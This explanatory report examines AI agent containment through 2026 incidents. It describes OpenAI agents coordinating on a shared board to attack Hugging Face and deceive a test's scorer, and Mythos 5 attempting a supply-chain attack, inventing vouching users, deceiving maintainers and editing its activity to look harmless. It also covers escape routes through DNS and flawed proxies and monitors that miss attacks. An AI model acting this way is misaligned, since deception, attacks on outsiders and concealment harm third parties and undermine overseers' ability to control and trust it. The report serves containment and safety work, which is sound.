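METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone came to cooperate. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

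The board started when one agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. An agent with the same task and a much larger budget then took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled had received work that originated with this coordinator.

The agents developed rules for claiming shared resources, pausing each other's work and vetoing plans. Some later signed their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. These rules did not always work. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied. Some agents also agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results would help the other agents.

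Most of this effort went into deceiving the program that scored the test. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this. The agents could have submitted the flags immediately, so attacking Hugging Face gained them nothing.

OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR puts more weight on their interest in the scorer. It labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and found that about 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, and many agents had both motives.

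Impossible tasks contributed to the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope and attacked it anyway. METR also found one agent that refused to take part.

The transcripts were so long that METR's staff relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of them. METR found that this analysis was often unreliable and could not rule out that the model had been deceptive. METR's counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than its descriptions of motives, because they depend less on a model's judgement.

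For an operator, the most important consequence of a shared service is that one agent's discovery becomes available to all of them. Suppose each agent has an independent chance *p* of finding a way out. The chance that at least one of *N* agents finds it is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose each of 1,200 agents independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out of its environment, a number invented for illustration. The chance that at least one gets out is then about 70%. On average only about one escapes if the agents cannot communicate, but if they share a message board, one agent can post the way out and all the others can follow. An egress limit should therefore also cover traffic between agents, for example by giving each agent its own copy of a service or making a shared service read-only.

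### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had at least three chances to act before agents entered Hugging Face: the team's observation in late May, the alert in June and the crash in July. In June, responders found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the board or understand its significance. They fixed the flaw they had found and restarted the test.

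One probable reason is that the test was supposed to involve hacking, so signs of hacking looked normal. The information was also spread across several teams. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI for ignoring the May observation and for rebuilding the service without patching a known flaw in its Linux kernel. METR did not examine OpenAI's response, so the public account of these warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

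Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped detect the break-in, and that the attacker's log contained more than 17,000 events. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI discovered its agents' involvement three days later.

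Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access keys. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build defences and for details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes OpenAI promising a technical report, which appeared on 26 August. JFrog released an Artifactory update, and Willison points out that its notes credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities.

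OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model's weights, stopped all use of the model on 25 July and delayed other training. It also removed Artifactory from the agents' environment and made broader changes to its isolation and monitoring.

### Open paths, flawed proxies and misused services

Egress limits fail in different ways that need different fixes. One failure is an open path, a route that no control covers. Anthropic's evaluation incidents began with open paths. Green describes another case from September 2026, in which an OpenAI agent reached a remote chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest internal model. Operators can close such paths by refusing all traffic by default, including DNS lookups. CoSAI recommends testing for any remaining open paths before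 every agent run.

A flawed proxy covers the right route but has a bug. OpenAI's package service failed this way when agents made it relay their requests. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reports that the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in October in Vercel Sandbox, a tool for running code in isolation. The flaw could let data leave through an approved server, and Vercel had no patch yet, according to the article. A patch, a second barrier and a simpler service all help. OpenAI's agents would have had far less to exploit in a read-only store of packages with no internet connection, although someone would have had to add each new package by hand.

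When an agent misuses an allowed service, the software works as designed but the permission is too broad. The Cowork disclosure is an example, so Anthropic's explanation that its home-made proxy was the weak part doesn't fit well. A proxy that thousands of companies had tested would also have let the files through if it only checked the destination. OpenAI's message board is another example, at least in its early form, because agents wrote to it using credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a flaw.

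Misuse is also the hardest of these failures to detect afterwards. Anthropic warns that if injected text leads an agent to send data out through an approved service, the transfer appears in the log only as a successful, authorised request. The main protection is to tie each approved domain to particular accounts and operations.

Egress limits help most against prompt injection and tricked users, where the attacker usually needs the agent to send something out. They don't stop an agent from deleting last year's sales figures by mistake, since nothing has to leave the machine.

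## Capability: why a tier that was enough may stop being enough

Running agents behind the same tier for a year without trouble gives an operator reason to trust that tier only with those agents. A more capable model may find a way past it that earlier models missed. UK AISI had a version of this problem in July 2026, when agents in one of its tests targeted real people over an internet connection. The institute had considered that connection an acceptable risk with earlier models.

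### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for strengthening containment as models improve has three premises:

- A tier holds only if the agent cannot get past it or does not try.
- As agents become more capable, they can get past more limits and do more damage afterwards.
- Training makes an agent less likely to try, but has not brought the chance to zero.

If all three are true, a tier's success with one model does not show that it will hold the next.

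Because a tier can hold for two different reasons, a clean record is ambiguous. The chance that an agent crosses a boundary during a task is

P(crossing) = P(agent tries) × P(attempt succeeds)

A record without crossings shows only that the attempt rate multiplied by the success rate is small. Suppose the shop's agent tries to leave its container in one task per thousand and always fails. After 10,000 tasks, the shop has had about ten attempts and no crossings. It then switches to a model that tries half as often but succeeds half the time. Over the next 10,000 tasks, it should expect five attempts and two or three crossings, so the container is no longer enough even though the agent tries to leave less often. If the shop had logged attempts as well as crossings, it would have had some warning.

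A more capable agent can do more damage, partly because it can do more with whatever it reaches and partly because operators give useful agents more access. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Its developers now routinely grant such access.

Greater skill weakens some limits more than others. If the database password is not on the agent's machine, a better agent gains nothing by searching that machine for it. But a container with an undiscovered flaw protects much less against an agent that is good at finding flaws.

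The premise about training rests on the evidence so far, and a developer could in principle prove it wrong. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts. In Siren, which involved no attacker, the newest models still sometimes misused what they found outside the sandbox.

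### Two measures of cyber capability

UK AISI has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 and has had to build harder tests to keep up. Some of these are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must complete a long chain of steps to reach a target. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was significantly better than its predecessors at these multi-step attacks.

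A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed one range, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts, and another, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate (11% to 60% is plausible for Cooling Tower), but three successes are enough to show that the model can complete it. Mythos 5 followed in June.

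These scores are relevant because breaking out of a sandbox takes similar skills, such as finding a weakness and combining several steps. But a range has an intended route to its target, so the scores don't measure how long a well-configured sandbox would hold. SandboxEscapeBench measures escape more directly, and Mythos Preview solved every task in it at least once.

### What happened at UK AISI in July 2026

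Between 25 and 28 July, UK AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one. It ran seven models 122 times, and agents went beyond the test's scope in ten of those runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs in which Mythos 5 took them.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
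|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from one long run. Mythos 5 searched the internet for projects related to its exercise and mistook an unconnected open-source project for part of it. It then attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). It proposed malicious code to the project, invented other users to vouch for the code, and sent deceptive messages to the maintainers. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left public messages and working accounts for other agents, which later agents found and used.

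No agent tried to break out of UK AISI's virtual machines, so the isolation was never tested. The other tiers were absent or weak. UK AISI allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because the instruction had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

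### What caused the incident and what limited the harm

UK AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to agents persistently pursuing a hard task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it look as though agents could solve the task only by going out of scope, but in other runs they went out of scope even though they had what they needed to solve it as intended. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, but nobody had built a system to monitor the evaluation itself.

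UK AISI found no real-world harm from the incident. A maintainer of the open-source project refused the malicious code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. UK AISI's staff stopped every run within about an hour of discovering the problem. The institute acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this was due more to alert people than to any technical barrier.

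UK AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The connection was no less secure in July than before, but the models using it had changed. The institute wrote more generally in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that recent progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk.

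After the incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most work at the end of September, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs evaluations. Staff must now justify internet access each time. In a later post, UK AISI (2026) writes that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

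### Why the counts do not give a rate for ordinary use

The 21% rate of misbehavior for Mythos 5 (nine out of 43) comes from agents that had orders to hack, an open internet connection and no cyber classifiers. Some also had a prompt that seemed to rule out any permitted solution. Almost none of these conditions apply when a developer asks an agent to fix a delivery-date test, so the figure shouldn't be read as a general rate of misbehavior.

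The figure is also uncertain for the test itself. If the 43 runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, but they weren't fully independent, since some agents used accounts that others had left behind. Counting actions instead of runs would be even less reliable, because one persistent agent took most of them.

The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence. If their 44 runs were split about evenly, each model had about nine. A model that goes out of scope in 10% of runs would still have a 39% chance of staying in scope for all nine.

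UK AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing and does not claim to know how likely such activity is. In August, it planned an independent review by METR, but it was still sharing transcripts with METR when it published its own alignment investigation in the autumn. The published analyses therefore come from the organisation that ran the test and the company that made the main model.

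### The same temptation, offered to eight models

That investigation, which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, examined whether the July attack was an isolated case. The researchers created 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each one named a permitted target and gave the agent a summary of earlier failed attempts. They ran each exercise two to five times per model and recorded how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, as well as the reasons agents wrote down for holding back.

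| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
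| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both attempted to deliver an attack in 0% of runs, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it would not work. An operator who looked only at the rates would trust the two models equally. OpenAI's next models attempted delivery in 7% and 32% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think practical obstacles may partly explain why rates rose with capability, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

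Both increases have caveats. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet, although the attacks were out of scope either way. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of 200 runs. It might have attacked more often if it could have continued, which would have narrowed the gap between it and Mythos 5. The reasons in the table come from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect why they acted as they did.

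The researchers also resumed the July attack in simulation. They started from a summary of the agent's earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs.

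Five other models also frequently continued in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. Opus 5.5 was the only model compared that never continued. For some of the five, the gap was smaller or absent when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Operators therefore can't measure propensity by asking a model what it would do, because it may give the right answer and then act differently in the middle of a long task.

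### Fewer plain errors, more unexpected routes

As models improve, they make fewer obvious errors but more often take unexpected routes to a goal. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. In another case, a model identified which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

At the shop, a weak agent might edit the wrong file and break the delivery dates further, which would show up when the tests run. A stronger agent would probably fix the dates, but if it needed the courier's test server, it might find an old password in the project's history and log in. The tests would still pass, so the developer might never learn about the login.

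As agents become more capable, some tiers remain more effective than others. Approval prompts and reviews work best on errors that are easy to recognise. A list of forbidden actions becomes less useful, because a capable agent is more likely to find a route the list doesn't cover. Limits that allow only what the task needs remain more effective, because their author doesn't have to predict the route.

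Skilled agents still make ordinary mistakes, and those mistakes can do more harm. The July attack began with a mistake about which project belonged to the exercise. A less capable agent might have made the same mistake and then failed to create an account.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic considered the model both its best-aligned so far and the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. When such a model does misbehave, it can do more harm, and its methods are harder for people to oversee because they are less intuitive. The most severe incidents in the system card involved earlier versions of the model, before Anthropic had applied its most effective training.

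### Do newer models make the argument obsolete?

Results from Anthropic's recent models cast doubt on the premise that training leaves a propensity worth worrying about. In UK AISI's simulated exercises, the rate of attempted attacks fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, and Siren shows improvement too. Anthropic also reports that biased reasoning has decreased over time across its production models, with Mythos 5 as an outlier. If so, the July incident may be better evidence about one badly trained model than about capability in general.

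There are two reasons not to relax a tier on this evidence. First, the newer Claude models suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the decline comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Second, Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs, but even if no model had suspected a test, that result would be compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 1%.

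The improvement has also not been steady. An operator who replaced Opus 4.8 with the more capable Mythos 5 would have seen the share of runs with attacks rise from 8% to 60%. Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single cause, so nobody can rule out that the next model will be another outlier. The objection shows that capability and propensity need not rise together, but not that an operator can know a new model's propensity in advance.

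### Misconfiguration or skill?

Several of the year's incidents took little skill to start, which seems to count against the premise that more capable agents can get past more barriers. In Anthropic's four incidents, a faulty setup had already put the models online. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Four in 481 million is not a failure rate, because the models had no such opening in most of those transcripts, but it does suggest that serious cases depend on unusual conditions.

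In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that people have lumped different failures together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, tests at Anthropic and Meta had internet access by accident, and UK AISI provided it deliberately. In all of these cases, he argues, nobody was monitoring the agents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," says Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who worries that talk of AI going rogue hides the human decisions behind these events.

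Both are right that people made avoidable mistakes, and that a better sandbox is not always the remedy. But an open path does damage only if an agent finds it and can use it. At UK AISI, all seven models took the same test with internet access, and five took no unsanctioned action. OpenAI's incident involved skill as well as mistakes, since its agents used previously unknown flaws to reach the internet. Operators will keep making configuration errors, and as agents become more skilful, each error is likely to do more damage.

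Mitchell's explanation covers why the agents attacked something, but it doesn't fully explain why they attacked outsiders when a permitted target was available. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, takes the fact that the same behaviour appeared at several developers as a sign that it is hard to train away, because those companies have strong financial reasons to get rid of it.

### Results with the safeguards switched off

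UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all ran these tests without some of the safeguards that protect released products. Willison is not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets. An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that UK AISI's conditions "do not reflect ordinary use".

This objection does not refute any of the three premises, but it limits what the incidents can show. They show how a model behaves when operators have removed a layer of action checks, so they probably overstate the danger to an ordinary customer. They are a better guide to the danger for organisations that run models without those checks, including developers and their testing partners.

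Safeguards may also stop being enough as models become more capable. A classifier that catches one model's attacks may not catch the next model's, especially if that model describes its actions as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's warning that, in one of its own incidents, a monitor reviewing transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack look legitimate.

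### Withholding a model from general release

A developer that can't limit the damage a model might do can restrict access to it. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview could do too much damage for general release. It instead gave access through Project Glasswing, a security-testing alliance with other AI developers and companies. Anthropic expects wider release of similarly capable models to be appropriate once defenders have strengthened critical systems and safeguards have matured.

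Restricting access differs from the four tiers because it limits who can give the agent orders without changing what the agent can do. A stronger sandbox at Anthropic would not have had the same effect, because customers run agents in their own environments, and an attacker who wants to use a model for hacking will not choose a sandbox that prevents it. Restricting access reduces the number of people who can make harmful requests and the number of badly configured environments where the model will run. It also gives defenders time to find and fix flaws.

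The drawback is that many people with legitimate work for the model cannot use it. Anthropic later adopted a compromise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the company offers Mythos 5 only by invitation through Glasswing, while a sibling model, Fable 5, is generally available with safety classifiers.

Restricting a model's release does little to prevent overeager acts by agents that approved users run. UK AISI was using Mythos 5 as a trusted tester, and the model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face had never been released outside OpenAI. Organisations with early access to the most capable models therefore need the strongest containment, but they are also the most likely to switch off safeguards to measure what those models can do.

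## Autonomy: what changes when fewer people are watching

An agent may need stronger containment even if its model stays the same. The shop's developer might begin by approving every command, later let the agent run while they answer email, and eventually schedule it to work overnight.

### Five roles for the person

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they do without a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it act without the user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role.

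| Level | Person's role | What the person does | How the shop's delivery-date fix might go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent when needed | The developer finds the faulty calculation and asks the agent to suggest a correction |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any time | The developer rewrites the calculation while the agent writes new tests |
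| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | The agent plans and makes the fix, but asks how public holidays should count |
| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles and approves serious actions | The agent fixes the code alone and asks only before publishing it |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off | The agent fixes and publishes the code, and the developer reads about it in the morning |

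Up to level 3, the developer hears about the plan before the agent has done most of the work. At level 4, they see only the actions that trigger a request for approval. At level 5, they cannot approve or correct anything, so only rules and classifiers check the agent's actions.

Feng and colleagues raise two problems with level 4. Users who lose interest may approve requests without reading them, and an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are serious enough to need approval. If the shop's agent classifies publishing as routine, it will never request approval. A fixed rule in the harness that stops every publishing command avoids the second problem, because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

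They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make an exception for closed environments, such as a sandbox, where containment rather than supervision keeps the agent's actions from affecting the outside world.

### A weak agent left alone and a strong agent under supervision

*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) grades agents by what they can do. A *thinker* reasons, plans and remembers. A *doer* also uses tools, so a wrong conclusion can lead to a deleted file or an unwanted payment. A *society* is a group of agents that communicate and divide up work. This scale helps an operator work out which attacks could affect an agent, but it doesn't measure how closely anyone is watching, since a doer might ask for approval before every command or never ask.

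*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another scale, by Morris and colleagues, that links higher autonomy to greater capability. The label "consultant" can cause confusion, because it describes the AI in this scale but the person in the scale by Feng and colleagues.

Suppose the shop uses a small, cheap model to sort customers' emails every night with nobody watching. Its only tool moves messages between folders. During the day, a much stronger model works on the checkout code with access to the live site, and the developer reads every command before it runs. The email agent has much more autonomy than the checkout agent but much less capability.

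If the email agent misfiles one message in a thousand, it makes about two errors in a night of 2,000 emails, which staff can easily correct. The checkout agent might make only one serious error in 10,000 commands, but that error could stop all sales. The main protection against it is the developer reading the agent's commands. If the developer stopped reading them, the shop would need a limit that works without the developer, such as having the agent work on a copy of the site.

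Because autonomy depends partly on how an agent is built, researchers can estimate it without running the agent. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* scores the code around a model by the impact the agent could have and the oversight it receives. Feng and colleagues see code inspection as a useful first check but also want to observe how the agent works with a user. In their proposed test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent reaches that rate.

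That test measures how much help an agent needs to finish its work, which may be less than the supervision it needs to be safe. For example, an agent that finished every task by going outside its scope would appear to need no help.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people supervise agents in real work. It uses complete Claude Code sessions and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which customers use to build their own agents. For privacy reasons, the researchers had Claude classify the data and could not read it themselves.

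| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | More than 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that new users rarely need to interrupt the agent because they approve each step, while experienced users let it run and intervene when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users are still supervising the agent.

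However, the reasons for interrupting were more about progress than danger. The most common were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of these interruptions may have prevented harm, but an interruption comes too late for a command that takes effect at once. A developer could stop an agent that is gradually rewriting the wrong file, but probably not one that deletes a database table in under a second.

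The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before declining somewhat. The growth was smooth, even when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that it came not only from greater capability but also from users gaining trust and attempting more ambitious tasks.

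People were less involved in harder work. In the API sample, a person had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls seemed irreversible, such as those that sent emails to customers, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample.

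Agents also provide some of the supervision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent can detect its own uncertainty. It would not have helped with Claude Opus 4.7, which wrongly assumed during Anthropic's evaluation that it had permission to attack a real company.

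These figures predate August 2026, when auto mode became the default for individual and team subscriptions. New users on those plans no longer start by approving each action, so the pattern may have changed.

Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Containment mostly concerns execution decisions, and the agent made the other 80% of those.

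The study also had a model rate each user's expertise at the task. A novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12, so the people best able to judge an agent's actions have more of them to judge per prompt.

### How small risks add up

As autonomy rises, an agent takes more actions that nobody reviews. The formula used earlier for many agents looking for a way out also works for many actions by one agent. If each action independently has a probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* actions is

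P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to auto mode's miss rates of 17% on overeager acts and 7% on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks.

| Overeager acts | Chance of at least one miss at 17% | Chance of at least one miss at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 7% |
| 3 | 43% | 20% |
| 10 | 84% | 52% |
| 25 | 99% | 84% |

Cutting the miss rate from 17% to 7% would let the agent attempt 25 overeager acts, up from ten, at about the same overall risk. If a team gave its agents ten times as much unsupervised work and overeager acts rose in proportion, the overall risk would be about four times what it was before the improvement.

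Overeager acts are a small share of what an agent does. If there are 20 for every 10,000 harmless commands, as in the earlier example, about 5,000 commands would produce ten. One agent working with a developer might take weeks to run that many commands, but 50 agents running 100 each could do it overnight.

The calculation assumes that misses are independent, which they probably are not. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had wrongly treated the act as authorised. If one vague request leads to ten similar acts, the classifier may well allow all ten or block all ten. If it always did one or the other, the chance of at least one miss would stay at 17%. The average number of misses would still be 1.7, but they would come less often and ten at a time.

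### Testing independence on prompt injection

The Gray Swan figures that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.7 allow a rough test of independence, though for attacks on a model and not for a classifier's misses. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The measured figure was only 5% to 6%, even though the attackers could adapt their methods between attempts, which should have helped them.

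One possible explanation is that some targets are vulnerable and others are not. Suppose 8% of targets had a weakness that each attempt had a 1.25% chance of finding, and the rest were immune. A single attempt would succeed 0.1% of the time on average, but 100 attempts per target would compromise only about 5.7% of targets.

Rounding could also explain the gap. A true rate of 0.06% rounds to 0.1%, and at that rate at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 5.8% of the time. The published figures are too coarse to show whether the attempts were independent, but they do show that an attacker with 100 attempts was roughly 50 times as likely to succeed as an attacker with one.

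Independence also matters when an operator adds a second reviewer, because a reviewer that tends to miss the same commands as the first adds little protection. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands. Anthropic's counts imply that testers refused 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

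### Three products for different users

In May 2026, Anthropic compared the containment of its three main agent products, which differ in how much they expect of the user.

| | Code execution in claude.ai | Claude Code | Cowork (original design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise it relies on | None | The ability to read shell commands | None |
| Access | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The developer's own computer, within the sandbox's limits for shell commands | A folder the user chooses, plus any services they connect |
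| Blast radius of the code it runs | That container | Changes to the project folder, and most other files for reading | The chosen folder, until the user connects services |
| Main cost | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's files | The user's attention | Starting and running a whole virtual machine |

The claude.ai design does not rely on the user's judgement. Anthropic mainly wanted to protect its own servers and keep customers' sessions apart.

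Claude Code at first relied on approval prompts because Anthropic expected developers to recognise dangerous commands, but approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic then added a sandbox that covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (programs that run automatically at set points) run outside the sandbox.

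Cowork is for office workers, most of whom can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their judgment. In the original design, even the harness ran inside the virtual machine, so no injected prompt could get a program outside it to make an exception.

With this design, if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and the agent could not help the user find out why. So Anthropic moved the harness onto the user's computer and kept code execution inside the virtual machine. It considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses that code can reach.

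Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because they were hard to audit there. The virtual machine no longer confines those tools, so containment now depends partly on which ones the administrator allows. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reported that researchers had found a way across Cowork's boundary on Macs and that Anthropic had partly mitigated the problem.

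A company's security software cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to retrieve event logs later, which Anthropic acknowledges is not live monitoring. The lack of live monitoring matters most for agents at the observer level, because the person's only control is the off switch and they need to know when to use it.

By October, Anthropic had moved Cowork's virtual machine to the cloud. An Anthropic employee quoted in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) explained that users disliked the machine's use of disk space and battery, its effect on performance, and the fact that work stopped when they closed their laptops. Each session now has its own sandbox, and the desktop app fetches files from the user's computer when the agent needs them.

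An agent that broke out of the new virtual machine would presumably reach cloud infrastructure before it reached the user's computer, although the route for fetching files remains. The change also gives the agent more autonomy, because it can keep working after the user closes the laptop.

### Whether isolation should depend on the user's skill

Anthropic concludes from these designs that isolation should match the user's ability to oversee the agent. It warns against both slowing down experts and trusting non-experts too much. The principle is convincing for non-experts, who cannot check a command they cannot read, but less convincing for experts, who may be able to oversee an agent and still not do it. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, and experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically in over 40% of sessions.

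A randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 suggests that experts may defer to an agent even when they are paying attention. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with a coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four decisions in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the analysts did not know that its preference was random.

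The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. This suggests that an expert's approval may add little independent judgement, and that asking the expert later may not reveal this. However, both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the trial did not test whether analysts would notice a dangerous action.

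Expertise also varies by task. Anthropic's example is a senior engineer who is a beginner when asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language. A company that set isolation by job title would give that engineer the same freedom in that language as in a familiar one.

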